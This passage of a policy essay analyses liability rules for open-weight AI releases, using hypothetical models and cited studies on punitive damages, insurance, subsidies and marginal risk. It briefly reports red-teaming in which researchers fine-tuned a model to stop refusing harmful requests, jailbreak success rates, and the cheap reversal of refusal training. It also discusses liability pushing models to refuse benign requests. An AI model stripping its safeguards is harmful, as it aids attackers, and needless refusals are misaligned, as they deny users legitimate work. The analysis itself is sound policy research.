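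Weil defines *CT* as expected harm, but he also suggests that juries could use the actual harm. The choice matters when the incident was unlikely. If C causes only the $100 million incident, a jury that used the actual harm would award $2 billion in punitive damages. But the incident had only a 10% chance, so the developer's expected payment before the release would have been only $200 million. A jury that used the expected harm of $10 million would award $20 billion, far more than the developer owns. Either award would deter C.

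The formula is meant to stop developers from preventing only small incidents while leaving the large risk unchanged. A measure that reduces ordinary harm but not *N* lowers the compensation a developer expects to pay, but not the punitive damages. Weil notes an exception for measures that eliminate the smaller harms completely, since nobody could then sue. In replies to readers, he accepts that companies might remove the warning incidents "without doing very much to mitigate the catastrophic risk", and says this is why the elasticity should carry so much weight.

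For C, the developer would only have to make the incidents less likely, not eliminate them. It might train the model to refuse amateur criminals, while a skilled group could still remove the safeguards and attack the grid. If that reduced the chance of the $100 million incident from 10% to 0.3%, expected payments would fall from $525 million to about $40 million, even if punitive damages took all the developer's assets. The developer would publish, and the catastrophe would be as likely as before. Punitive damages would deter the release only if the chance of the incident were above 0.5%.

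### Estimating a disaster that did not happen

*N* is much harder to estimate than the lost wages or pain and suffering that juries often assess. Weil proposes that evaluators list the ways a model could cause a catastrophe. For each, they would estimate the chance that the model is capable of causing it and the chance that it would do so if capable. Adding up the expected harms gives a minimum for *N*, since the evaluators may have missed some possibilities. They would have to base their estimates on what the developer knew or should have known before release, without treating the later incident as evidence about these probabilities.

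In a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, Weil calls this "a formidable epistemic challenge", but he argues that any policy for reducing AI risk depends on some estimate of that risk. He told AXRP that juries need not be accurate as long as they are not biased in one direction, because a developer responds to what it expects to pay on average. This argument is weaker when an award could bankrupt the developer. Suppose the right award is $5 billion, but half of juries would award $10 billion and the other half nothing. The average award is right, but a developer with $5 billion could pay only half of the larger award, so it would expect to pay $2.5 billion on average.

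The economist Robin Hanson has proposed a stricter formula that would leave less to juries. As AXRP's host describes it, damages would rise with the number of items a case met on a checklist of ways AI could kill everyone. Weil considers the weights arbitrary and points out that many of the items, such as whether a system is self-improving, are matters of degree. He would welcome a good, simpler formula and thinks a legislature could require juries to use it.

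Current law would also have to change. Courts generally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* acknowledges that there is no precedent for basing them on harm that never happened. Weil thinks courts could change both rules but probably won't, so he puts more hope in legislation. The US Constitution limits how far punitive damages can exceed compensation, though that limit may not matter when warning incidents are common. If C's incident has a 10% chance, punitive damages of just over $150 million, one and a half times the compensation, are enough to deter the release, but if it has a 1% chance, they would have to be about 24 times the compensation.

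### Missing warnings and missing evidence

Weil's proposal can work without any incident occurring, because a developer that expects to face punitive damages may hold back a dangerous model. But the developer has to believe that a smaller incident would probably come before the catastrophe. Weil concedes that his framework "wouldn't work very well" if the people running AI companies expect such warnings to be rare, and that catastrophes that come without them would require other policies. A biological attack might be one such catastrophe, since a group that used C to make a contagious virus would have little reason to carry out a small attack first.

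Weil assumes that once a system proves dangerous, its developer will withdraw and retrain it. The developer of C could not withdraw its published weights, and if punitive damages had bankrupted it, it would have nothing left to pay the victims of a later catastrophe. Punitive damages could still discourage the release, but a warning after release would do less good than it would with a hosted model.

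The other difficulty is proving which model the criminals used. In *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan distinguish judgment-proof defendants, who cannot pay the full damages, from disappearing defendants, whom victims never bring to court. Investigators are most likely to trace the model after a catastrophe, but C's developer could not pay for that harm. Weil's remedy depends on evidence from smaller incidents, which attract less investigation.

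If victims could trace one in four incidents to C, a 10% chance of an incident would become a 2.5% chance of punitive damages. The developer would expect to pay about $150 million and would still host the model rather than publish it. If victims could trace fewer than one in 20 incidents to C, the developer would publish the model.

Courts sometimes help victims who lack evidence of causation. In *Zuchowicz v United States* (1998), which Ramakrishnan cites, Judge Guido Calabresi ruled that if an act is negligent because it makes a particular kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident then happens, a court can conclude that the negligence caused it. Ramakrishnan expects this reasoning to help victims of an AI-assisted cyberattack when they have strong evidence that the developer was careless. Strict liability does not require proof of carelessness, so judges applying it might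 either relax the rules on causation less openly or apply them more strictly.

*Zuchowicz* would not help victims who don't know which model the attacker used. When people harmed by the drug DES sued, courts let them recover from each manufacturer according to its share of the market. Courts might similarly divide liability for a cyberattack by each model's number of downloads. But DES was the same drug whoever made it, while some models are far more dangerous than others. The developer of a popular, harmless model would end up paying for harm caused by C.

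### Compulsory insurance

Developers have little reason to buy enough insurance voluntarily. In Shavell's 1986 example, the person with $30,000 who buys $100,000 of cover spends 70% of the premium on losses his victims would otherwise have borne. For C, a fair premium for full cover would be $2 billion, and nearly 99% of it would pay for losses beyond the developer's assets.

A legislature could make insurance a condition of release. In an example from Shavell's 2005 article, someone with $100,000 in assets has a 1% chance of doing $1 million of harm, so without insurance he expects to pay $1,000. If the law makes him buy $500,000 of coverage, he pays a $5,000 premium before he starts.

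Required insurance could deter C's developer without covering the whole harm. Weil told AXRP in 2024 that liability policies tended to stop at around $10 billion, which he agreed would cover roughly 1,000 deaths. If C's developer had to buy that much cover, a fair premium would be $50 million. It would still expect to lose $25 million of its own assets, so the total cost of $75 million would exceed its gain and it would host the model.

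A government could instead require developers to own a minimum amount of assets. Shavell finds that such a rule keeps out people with too little at stake but also stops some activities that are worth their risks. If the minimum were over $10 billion, this developer could not publish C, but it could not publish A or B either. Compulsory insurance can have a similar effect on poor developers. Suppose a small laboratory with $1 million wanted to publish A. A fair premium for full cover would be $2 million, which the laboratory could not afford until the release had brought in its $5 million gain. Weil proposes scaling the required cover to a model's dangerous capabilities, which would avoid some of this problem.

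Insurance can also make people careless, because someone else will pay. Shavell concludes that insurance improves care when insurers can observe precautions and adjust the premium, but generally weakens care when they cannot. Open release makes precautions easier to observe, because the developer completes most of them before it publishes the weights. An insurer could inspect the tests and safeguards then, although it could not see what strangers later did with the model.

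Insurers may be unwilling to cover AI catastrophes, and they can go bankrupt too. Logue (2026), in *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, argues that whether a company should pay regardless of fault depends partly on who can reduce the remaining risk and who can insure it. He would not make AI financial advisers pay for market losses, because a crash hits many customers together and is uninsurable. C raises a similar problem, because attackers in many countries could use its weights at once. Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Untangling AI Liability*, likewise expect the availability of insurance to influence how much liability is reasonable. Weil would let a company deploy a model only if it could find an affordable policy, so if no insurer would cover C, the company could not publish it.

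Other AI companies could take the place of an insurer. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes a proposal for shared residual liability, which would make frontier companies partly responsible for each other's catastrophic failures. Suppose that 20 companies with $5 billion each had to pay for the harm C caused. The 19 that did not develop C would together expect to lose $475 million, while its developer could gain $50 million. They would therefore have good reason to talk the developer out of publishing the model or pay it to host the model instead. The proposal's supporters also expect companies to develop and share better safety technology. But the other companies would have to learn about the danger before the upload, and even the companies' combined assets would cover only a quarter of the harm.

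### Developers who think the risk is negligible

With $5 billion in assets, C's developer would host the model only if it believed the chance of catastrophe was above 1%, twice the true figure. With unlimited assets, that threshold would fall to one in 8,000. But a developer that believed the chance was one in 100,000 would publish the model even if it could pay the full $400 billion, because its expected liability would be only $4 million.

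When AXRP's host raised this problem, Weil called it a "fair critique" of liability without compulsory insurance. He gave the example of Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who he said did not really believe in existential risk from AI and so would not worry much about paying for it. The host replied that even with compulsory insurance, insurers might not know what to look for. Weil answered that this was a bigger problem for regulation, since a regulator has to know both how large the risk is and what companies should do about it.

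In arguing for insurance, Weil assumes that insurers are cautious because they lose money when they underestimate risks. But a developer can choose the most optimistic insurer. If one insurer put C's risk at one in 1,000, it would charge only $10 million for $10 billion of cover, and a developer that thought the risk was negligible would buy the policy and publish. An insurer with few reserves also has little to lose from such a mistake. The government would therefore have to make sure the insurer could pay, much as it regulates the solvency of banks.

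Weil also considers the ability to buy insurance "a pretty good proxy" for whether a model's benefits to society exceed its costs. This does not hold for B, because an insurer that estimated the risk accurately would charge three times what the developer stood to gain, and neither of them would have any reason to count the benefits to other people.

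## Benefits to others that the developer does not capture

If B's developer published the weights, it would keep less than 5% of the benefit, but under strict liability it would pay for all of the harm. Ramakrishnan considers this a powerful objection to strict liability for AI. Citing a 2008 article by the law professor Keith Hylton, he argues that it is inefficient to make people bear all the costs of an activity when they do not receive all its benefits. He adds that people who defend strict liability for AI often do not address this. The problem is worse for general-purpose technologies such as computers, the internet and large AI models, because they are especially likely to benefit people who never pay the maker.

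### All of the harm and part of the benefit

Let *b* be the benefit to others. Publishing is good for society when

*g* + *b* > *p* × *H*

A strictly liable developer that can pay in full publishes only when *g* alone exceeds *p* × *H*. Strict liability therefore stops a useful release whenever the expected harm is larger than *g* but smaller than *g* + *b*. It stops B, whose expected harm of $60 million falls between $20 million and $420 million. The same range for A is $5 million to $205 million, but A's expected harm is only $2 million, so the developer publishes. C's expected harm of $2 billion is far above its *g* + *b* of $550 million. A developer that could pay in full would therefore correctly withhold C, and nobody would have to measure *b*.

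Open weights make this range unusually wide. A company that hosts its model can charge for it and so recover some of what the model is worth to customers, but a company that publishes the weights has to compete with anyone else who wants to host them. In September 2025, customers could get OpenAI's closed model GPT-5 only from OpenAI and Microsoft, while 16 companies offered the open model DeepSeek-V3, according to *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025). This competition pushes prices towards the cost of running the computers. In MIT Sloan's account of the research, Nagle compared these hosts to Red Hat, which sells software and support built on the free operating system Linux.

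The developer does get something in return. *Economic Incentives of Open Source Foundation Models* describes how openness can help a company improve its next model and attract more customers later, at the risk of giving useful knowledge to rivals. Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* is more sceptical, saying that very few businesses have a real financial reason to build open models and that most that do so act out of "hope, principle, or generosity". A common explanation for Meta's release of Llama is that companies sometimes give away one product to increase demand for another, but this strategy is hard to justify when competing costs billions of dollars.

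Developers may therefore be less open than would be best for society, even without any liability. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025), a theoretical study by Fasheng Xu and colleagues, measures welfare as companies' profits plus the gains to consumers, leaving out harm to outsiders. In one example with illustrative numbers, welfare is about 60 when the developer chooses how open to be and 194 when the law requires full openness. Openness can also reduce welfare in this kind of model if rivals learn so much from a release that companies invest less.

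One way to correct the mismatch is to reduce the damages in proportion. If B's developer keeps 4.8% of the benefit and pays 4.8% of the harm, it expects to pay about $2.9 million, so it publishes. But it would take less care. Suppose a $1 million test would reduce B's expected harm by $10 million. The test would save the developer less than $500,000 in damages, so the developer would not run it. Victims would also bear more than 95% of their losses.

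### What open models save their users

The objection depends on how large *b* is. If B's benefit to others were below $40 million instead of $400 million, the total benefit would be less than the expected harm, and it would be right for strict liability to stop the release.

Nagle and Yue provide one of the few estimates of what real open models are worth. They used data from OpenRouter, a service that lets software developers buy access to many companies' models and that handled just under 1% of the market. In the summer of 2025, open models cost an average of 23 cents per million tokens (the pieces of text that models process), while closed models cost $1.86. The open models scored about 90% as high as the closed ones on a test of graduate-level science. Yet closed models still processed about 80% of the tokens and earned more than 95% of the revenue.

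The study's best-known figure is $24.8 billion a year. For each closed model that customers used between June and August, Nagle and Yue looked for an open model that was cheaper and did better on a benchmark. They calculated that switching would have saved customers about 70% of all spending on OpenRouter, and applied that percentage to an estimated $35.1 billion market. The $24.8 billion is therefore money that customers could have saved but did not. Nagle (2025) described such unrealised value as "left on the table" in *Revealing the Hidden Economics of Open Models in the AI Era*, a summary published by the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software and with which Nagle is affiliated.

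The value that open models actually delivered was much smaller. Nagle and Yue estimated that users of open models would have paid between $350 million and $1.23 billion more a year if those models had not existed and they had switched to the cheapest closed model that was at least as good. This figure is more useful for the argument about liability because it compares open weights with hosted models.

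B would be worth publishing only if it gave other people more than $40 million in benefits, or between 3% and 11% of what all open models together saved their users in 2025. A very popular release might do this, but most could not. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) analysed 851,000 models on Hugging Face with a combined 2.2 billion downloads, an average of only about 2,600 downloads per model. But very few of those models would carry $60 million of expected harm.

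The estimate probably leaves out much of the benefit, because it does not cover models that people fine-tune or run on their own computers, or what other developers learn from published weights. Nagle and Yue think these omitted benefits could be worth more than the savings they measured. Customers also now use open models much more. Tunguz, in *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models*, reports that they accounted for 69% of the tokens on OpenRouter in a later snapshot, compared with about 20% in Nagle and Yue's data. Tunguz is an investor, and he acknowledges that OpenRouter is not the whole AI economy.

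For other reasons, the total may overstate the benefit to society. Part of the saving is a transfer rather than a gain, because closed companies earn less when customers pay less. Some open developers may also have trained their models on the outputs of closed ones, a technique called distillation. Artzi argues in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* that, if so, open models are "largely hitchhiking on bills paid by the closed camp". Closed companies might respond by investing less in new models, which would leave everyone worse off. The total also does not measure the loss to society if one developer kept one model private, because many of its users could switch to another open model.

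One possible explanation in the study for the popularity of closed models is that customers prefer an established provider because they can hold it responsible if something goes wrong. Making open developers liable to business customers could therefore attract some of those customers to open models, although it would also make publishing models more expensive.

### Safety research, privacy and competition

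Some benefits of open weights have no obvious price. For example, if outside researchers studying an open model's internal workings find a way to detect deception, every developer can use it without paying the company that published the weights. Ramakrishnan suggests that even someone who wanted all AI development to stop might support certain open releases, because development will continue anyway and independent research could make it safer.

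Open weights can also protect privacy. A hospital can run an open model on its own computers without sending patients' records to an AI company. Widespread access may also prevent a few companies from controlling advanced AI. Ramakrishnan notes that if people around the world build on American models, the United States may have more influence over international standards.

These benefits are uncertain, however. In *Open-Access AI*, Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2024) argue that open weights do not guarantee innovation, accountability or wider control over AI. In a later article (2026), they say that openness enables independent oversight, but that large technology companies can also use it to entrench their power. Foreign adversaries can use it to save years of work and billions of dollars. A developer could argue in court that its release increased competition, and an opponent could reply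 that the release strengthened a hostile government.

Nobody has measured these benefits, but valuing them at zero would be a mistake. Deciding whether a model is worth publishing does not always require a precise figure. B needs only $40 million of benefits to others, from any source. C would need more than $1.45 billion in unmeasured benefits, on top of the $550 million in the example.

### Subsidies for open release

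Some people would accept the loss of B and might agree with the court in *Powell v Fall* that a business should close if it cannot earn enough to pay for the damage it does. Ramakrishnan answers with the example of vaccines, which protect many people besides those who buy them. He thinks the threat of liability has probably driven some useful vaccines off the market. He quotes the law professor Nora Freeman Engstrom, who found that research flourished and several new vaccines won approval after lawmakers shielded manufacturers from liability. This supports his point about external benefits, but vaccine makers, unlike the developer of B, have to satisfy a regulator before they can sell anything.

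Shavell and Weil would instead keep strict liability and subsidise the benefit. In a 2018 article that Ramakrishnan quotes, Shavell says that this combination, not negligence, is in principle the right response to external benefits. The government would have to offer B's developer just over $40 million to cover the gap between its gain and its expected damages, and other people would receive $400 million in benefits. If B then did its $3 billion of harm, the victims could recover their losses from the developer, whereas under negligence a careful developer would owe them nothing.

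Weil suggests rewarding these benefits with grants, tax credits and prizes, and notes that Congress already spends billions of dollars on such subsidies. He calls it a "poorly targeted implicit subsidy" to let AI companies impose risks on others without paying, because the companies that create the most danger would gain the most, whether or not their models were useful. But he accepts that reducing developers' liability could make sense if full liability would reduce the benefits to others by more than it reduced the risk, and if the government had no more precise way to reward those benefits. B easily meets the first condition, because strict liability would prevent $60 million of expected harm but eliminate $400 million in benefits to others. Weil's case for applying strict liability to B therefore depends on whether a suitable subsidy exists.

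Ramakrishnan doubts that a government could set such a payment. He writes that it would be difficult even for cars, and that AI models have far more uses, many of them unpredictable. This may be less of a problem for B than he suggests, because any payment between $40 million and $400 million would persuade the developer to publish and still leave the public better off. A government could also promise a prize and decide its size after seeing how people had used the model.

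A bigger problem is deciding which releases to subsidise. If the government paid $41 million for any open release, C's developer would gain $91 million from publishing. That exceeds the $75 million publishing would cost if the developer had to carry $10 billion of insurance, so it would publish C after all. The government could avoid this only by assessing how dangerous each model was before paying, which strict liability is supposed to make unnecessary.

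Ramakrishnan also argues that a general subsidy would not stop developers from making their models less useful. His example is a user who asks for computer code that could injure someone if misused, but who probably wants it for an innocent purpose. A strictly liable developer has a reason to make the model refuse, however large its subsidy. Suppose that B's ability to write such code is worth $100 million to others and $2 million to the developer, and accounts for $30 million of the expected harm. If the developer received $41 million for publishing B with or without this ability, it would remove the ability, because it would save $30 million in expected liability and lose $2 million. Society would lose $72 million overall.

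To prevent this, the government would have to subsidise particular capabilities. Ramakrishnan thinks a legislature is unlikely to create such a scheme, and that officials would need great expertise to run it. His objection is strongest for hosted models, because a developer can train them to refuse and then monitor attempts to get around the refusals. With open weights, other people can cheaply reverse that training, so it would reduce the developer's expected damages less. B's developer would have to prevent the model from learning the skill at all, which could make it worse at ordinary programming. For open models, the main decision is more often whether to publish, which a general subsidy can influence.

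The government could instead help to pay damages after an injury. Ramakrishnan points out that this would be a public compensation scheme for people harmed by AI. He thinks there may be a case for one if AI causes mass unemployment, but he sees no reason to make victims sue a developer before the government pays them. He also sees no reason the scheme must be limited to injuries from AI.

### Negligence and the whole benefit

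Negligence deals with B without a subsidy, because a court can weigh the benefits to everyone against the risk. The court does not need an accurate estimate of those benefits, since it will find that publishing was reasonable as long as it credits B with more than $40 million of the $400 million. The developer would still have to produce evidence of the benefits, and the start-ups and researchers who had benefited from B would probably not be in court, while the victims would be there describing their injuries.

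Trials are also expensive, and juries make mistakes, so even negligence could discourage useful releases. Ramakrishnan suggests that judges should dismiss many weak claims before they reach a jury. Judges sometimes do this by ruling that the defendant owed the victim no duty of care. In *Kuciemba v Victory Woodworks* (2023), which he cites, the Supreme Court of California refused to make employers liable when workers caught Covid-19 and infected their families, partly because it was concerned about the consequences for the community. A similar ruling could protect the developer of a useful model, but a ruling that covered all misuse of open weights would also protect the developer of C.

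A negligence rule alone does not stop C, because the developer has too little to lose. The table shows the effect of combining the two rules with compulsory insurance and subsidies, assuming that courts weigh risks and benefits correctly and insurers charge fair premiums.

| Rule | B | C |
|---|---|---|
| No liability | Publish | Publish |
| Strict liability | Host | Publish |
| Strict liability and $41 million for any open release | Publish | Publish |
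| Strict liability and up to $10 billion of compulsory insurance | Host | Host |
| The same insurance and $41 million for any open release | Publish | Publish |
| Negligence | Publish | Publish |
| Negligence and up to $10 billion of compulsory insurance | Publish | Host |

Only negligence with compulsory insurance produces the result that supporters of the deterrence reply want for both models, and it can do so even if courts sometimes err. The developer would publish B if it and its insurer thought the chance of a court wrongly finding the release negligent was below one in three. It would host C rather than publish it if they thought the chance of a court rightly finding C's release negligent was above two in three. However, the insurer would have to predict both what the model might do and how a court would judge the release, and B's victims would receive nothing if the developer had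 been careful.

### Generosity and charitable immunity

Exempting open models from liability altogether would be a simpler way to protect useful releases. Choi argues in his 2026 essay that this would revive charitable immunity, a discredited doctrine that once protected charities from lawsuits. Under it, a patient injured by a careless doctor at a charitable hospital might have been unable to recover damages from the hospital. Most American states have since abolished or limited the doctrine. Choi accepts that developers who donate AI models may do a lot of good, but he would still require them to take care.

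The argument is convincing against a complete exemption. If everyone benefits from an open model, it is hard to see why the people it injures should bear the losses from its developer's carelessness. An exemption would also cover C, which does more harm than good. Choi's essay gives less support to strict liability, because Choi defends a duty of due care. A developer can owe that duty and still argue that B's benefits made publishing it reasonable.

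The external benefit of a release also doesn't depend on the developer's generosity. The public would gain $400 million from B even if a company published it purely to damage a competitor, and would be worse off from C even if a company published it out of idealism. A safe harbour for AI developers, like the ones Choi describes for food donors, would do more good if it depended on the benefits and dangers of the release rather than the developer's motives.

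### Open releases in exchange for antitrust protection

*An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, published in October 2026 by the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, proposes a way to reward openness without spending public money. The paper notes that leading AI companies want Congress to protect them from antitrust law when they cooperate against security threats, including distillation by Chinese companies. It proposes granting this protection only if the companies publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after the models have passed independent risk evaluations.

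The institute's main concern is competition with China. Chinese models made up 41% of downloads on Hugging Face in the year to February 2026, compared with 36.5% for American ones. The institute argues that people choose Chinese models partly because American companies release open models irregularly, so nobody can plan around the next one. It also worries about the safety of Chinese models. In a 2025 test by a US government centre, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used common tricks to bypass its safeguards, compared with 8% for the American models in the comparison. If people switched from a less secure model to a new American release, outsiders would be safer, but the developer would receive nothing for it.

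B's developer would publish B even under strict liability if antitrust protection were worth more than $40 million to it. Unlike a cash subsidy for any open release, the proposal includes a check on the danger before the developer is rewarded. The safe harbour concerns antitrust law, so people harmed by a model could presumably still sue.

The reward would not depend on how useful each release was, so a company might meet the schedule with mediocre models. A start-up or university that had no need to cooperate with rivals would get little from the deal. If large companies used their protection to avoid competing with one another, the public would lose some of the benefit that open weights are supposed to bring. The institute also admits that few models may qualify, because they would have to be good enough to replace Chinese ones, safe enough to publish, and no threat to the companies' intellectual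 property. The scheme would also need competent evaluators. If they missed C's one-in-200 chance of catastrophe, its developer could publish the model and collect the reward.

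## Whether stopping one release reduces the danger

The calculations so far assume that keeping C's weights private would eliminate $2 billion of expected harm. That would be true only if criminals could neither download an equally capable model from another company nor do the same damage with a search engine and enough time.

Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds to what existing models and other tools already make possible. Liability that stops a release can prevent only this added harm, because the rest would happen anyway. A dangerous release may therefore not be worth deterring if it adds little risk.

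### What counts as added risk

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) proposes a six-step framework for estimating marginal risk. The analyst first identifies the threat and who might carry it out, then describes the risk that exists without open models and the existing defences against it. The analyst then presents evidence that open models add to the risk, estimates how easily defences could adapt, and states the uncertainties and assumptions. An analyst who skipped the existing risk might be alarmed that an open model gives accurate information about dangerous pathogens, without noticing that the same information is on the public internet.

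Kapoor and colleagues applied the framework to seven earlier studies, each of a different kind of misuse, and found six of them incomplete. They said these six could not show on their own that open models had made society less safe, but did not call them wrong. Their own preliminary analysis reached opposite conclusions about two threats. They thought open models added little to the risk that attackers would find software flaws automatically, since attackers had long had tools for this and defenders could use the models too. But they found a considerable added risk from fake sexual images of real people, because anyone could fine-tune an open image model to depict a particular person, and people had already done so.

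Both judgments date from February 2024. The one about software was based on the assumptions that defenders would still have better tools than attackers and that more capable models would not dramatically change the balance between them.

The answer also depends on what the analyst compares the release with. The figures for A, B and C compare publishing the weights with hosting the same model, and leave out what other developers might publish. Zhang (2026) points out in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* that comparisons of marginal risk need a shared baseline, which is often hard to establish. The same model might help an amateur a great deal and a government laboratory not at all. Zhang therefore wants developers to specify the attacker's skills, money and time before they test a model.

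The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which over 100 experts helped to prepare, warns that small increases in risk can add up over successive releases, even if each one looks acceptable (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Suppose a regulator ignored any release that added less than $50 million of expected harm, and companies published 20 models that each added $40 million. The total expected harm would be $800 million. This would be worthwhile if every model brought more than $40 million of benefits, but the regulator would not have checked. Each new model would also become part of the baseline for the next one, so the regulator would never see a large increase.

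Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework cannot be used to decide whether to release a model, because it has no method for weighing the benefits against the added risk. The deterrence reply depends on both the benefits and the added risk of a release, and the availability of other models can reduce each of them.

### Two experiments

In August 2025, OpenAI published gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since 2019. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI's researchers tried, before the release, to make the larger model as dangerous as they could. They imagined an attacker with technical skill and at least a million dollars' worth of computing, but unable to train such a model from scratch. They first rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests, which cut its refusals to nearly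 zero without making it less capable. They then trained one version on biology, with a web browser, and another on hacking puzzles.

They compared these versions with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" danger threshold. In biology, the altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's own tests and did worse on the others. It was generally the best of the open models, though often by a small margin. On four further tests, which OpenAI ran with the non-profit SecureBio, it averaged three to five points more than a browsing version of DeepSeek's R1. In cybersecurity, it scored below o3 on every test where the models' scores differed. Without hints, none of the models could complete a simulated attack on a network.

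Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release added only a small risk. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's internal safety group also found the altered versions to be below the High threshold.

OpenAI had an interest in this result because it wanted to publish the model it was studying. However, the researchers fine-tuned only their own model and not its open rivals, so they probably underestimated what attackers could already do and overestimated what gpt-oss added, which would work against the company's interest. On the other hand, they admit that their training data was limited and their software tools were simple, so a determined attacker might get more out of gpt-oss than they did. They also advise developers to consider a model's total risk as well as its marginal risk, for the same reason as Bengio and colleagues.

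A model that answers questions well in these tests may still be little help with laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five laboratory tasks that together modelled the process of making a virus. Half could use the internet but not AI models. The other half could also use leading closed models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety filters that companies normally run alongside them.

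Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) and five of the 76 without it (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. More of the group with AI succeeded at growing cells (68.8% versus 55.3%), though this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The group with AI also tended to get further through each task. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

The trial is good evidence that these models did not turn novices into competent virologists, but it does not show that they made no difference. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74 times, which would mean AI was a hindrance, to 2.62 times. The trial provides no evidence about experienced biologists.

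Open models have since caught up with the closed models of that summer. Epoch AI, a research institute, combines many tests into a single index. On that index, Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from April 2026, scores slightly higher than GPT-5, which OpenAI released two weeks before the trial ended.

### How far open models trail

If a company with one of the world's best models published its weights, it would give attackers something they could not yet download elsewhere. The added risk would depend on how soon another open model caught up.

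The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated this delay for hacking skills in July 2026. Its report, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, covers two leading Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier, and V4-Pro matched one from five months earlier. AISI also had the models attack a simulated company network, a 32-step task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released almost seven months before it, and V4-Pro did worse. Overall, AISI estimated that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed models, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025.

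Epoch AI's estimate for general ability is similar. In May 2026, Epoch calculated that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January, up from an earlier estimate of three. The gap was eight points on Epoch's index, about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. The lag therefore looks larger when measured in points than in months.

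Neither estimate is a reliable guide to the next release. AISI's simulated network had no human defenders, and AISI did not try to maximize the open models' performance. It also cautions that two closed models released in April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, were a large advance in hacking ability that open models might not match as quickly. Kimi K3, a later release, beat GLM-5.2 but was still well behind the leading American models on offensive cyber tasks, according to The Decoder's account of joint British and American tests.

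The lag gives a rough upper limit on what deterring a single release can achieve. If the most capable closed model stayed private, attackers might have to wait four to seven months for an equivalent. If the withheld model were no better than the best open ones, as OpenAI found gpt-oss to be on most biology tests, they would hardly have to wait. The case for deterrence is therefore strongest for a model well ahead of every open model.

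### C with a foreign rival

Suppose that C's harm and its benefits to others would accrue evenly over five years. Suppose also that a foreign company, which the victims cannot successfully sue, will publish an equally capable model six months after C's planned release. If C's developer keeps the weights private, the public is safer for only those six months, so deterrence averts $200 million of expected harm instead of $2 billion.

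The public also loses less, because start-ups and researchers would wait six months for an open model, which would cost them $50 million instead of $500 million. The developer might lose its whole $50 million gain, because customers would have adopted the rival model by the time it could respond. The total loss would then be $100 million. Keeping C private would still benefit society, but by only $100 million, compared with $1.45 billion if there were no rival.

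The table shows what happens under other assumptions. In every row, the developer loses its whole gain if it hosts C.

| Situation | Expected harm averted by hosting C | Benefits lost | Better for society |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rival | $2 billion | $550 million | Host |
| Equal rival after six months | $200 million | $100 million | Host |
| Equal rival after two months | $67 million | $67 million | No difference |
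| Equal rival after one month | $33 million | $58 million | Publish |
| Equal rival after six months, which replaces only half of C's later benefits | $200 million | $325 million | Publish |

Publishing C is therefore better if the rival arrives within two months, because withholding it would avert too little harm to justify the developer's loss. Publishing is also better if the rival takes six months but fails to replace more than about 22% of C's later benefits to others.

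That second possibility is the strongest form of the argument from foreign rivals. A critic who says that C adds no danger because other models are just as good usually cannot also say that the public would lose hundreds of millions of dollars without C, since the other models would serve the public too. The two claims are consistent only if the rival is a better substitute for criminals than for everyone else. This could well be true of a Chinese model, because a public agency might refuse to use it and a criminal would not care where it came from.

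A rival also reduces the loss from deterring the release of a harmless model. Under the same assumptions, keeping B private would avert $6 million of expected harm but lose $60 million of benefits, leaving the public $54 million worse off, compared with $360 million without a rival. It therefore matters less whether liability deters the right releases when close substitutes are on the way.

The figures are based on the assumption that the danger ends after five years, perhaps because defenders have learned to counter it by then. If the foreign model stayed dangerous for as long as C would have, deterrence would only postpone both the harm and the benefits by six months.

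### Developers beyond the reach of the courts

A common objection to liability in a single country is that it might stop domestic companies from publishing models while foreign rivals carry on. An American court can order a foreign company to pay damages, but the victims can collect only if the company has assets in the United States or a court elsewhere will enforce the judgment. The concern is realistic, since the two leading open models that AISI tested were Chinese.

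The objection assumes that foreign developers will publish their models regardless of what American developers do. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) gives a counterexample. The framework is a joint work of Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, and Z.AI, the Chinese company that makes the GLM models. According to the framework, Z.AI was concerned about the potential misuse of GLM-5.3 and first let only selected security partners test it. It then widened access, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. The framework also recommends suspending a release if the model crosses certain "red lines", such as for biological threats.

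This is a company's description of its own conduct, the framework is voluntary, and Z.AI did eventually publish the weights. But the example shows that a developer may hold back a model without any threat from an American court, so a foreign equivalent of C might arrive later than its developer's capabilities alone would suggest, or never.

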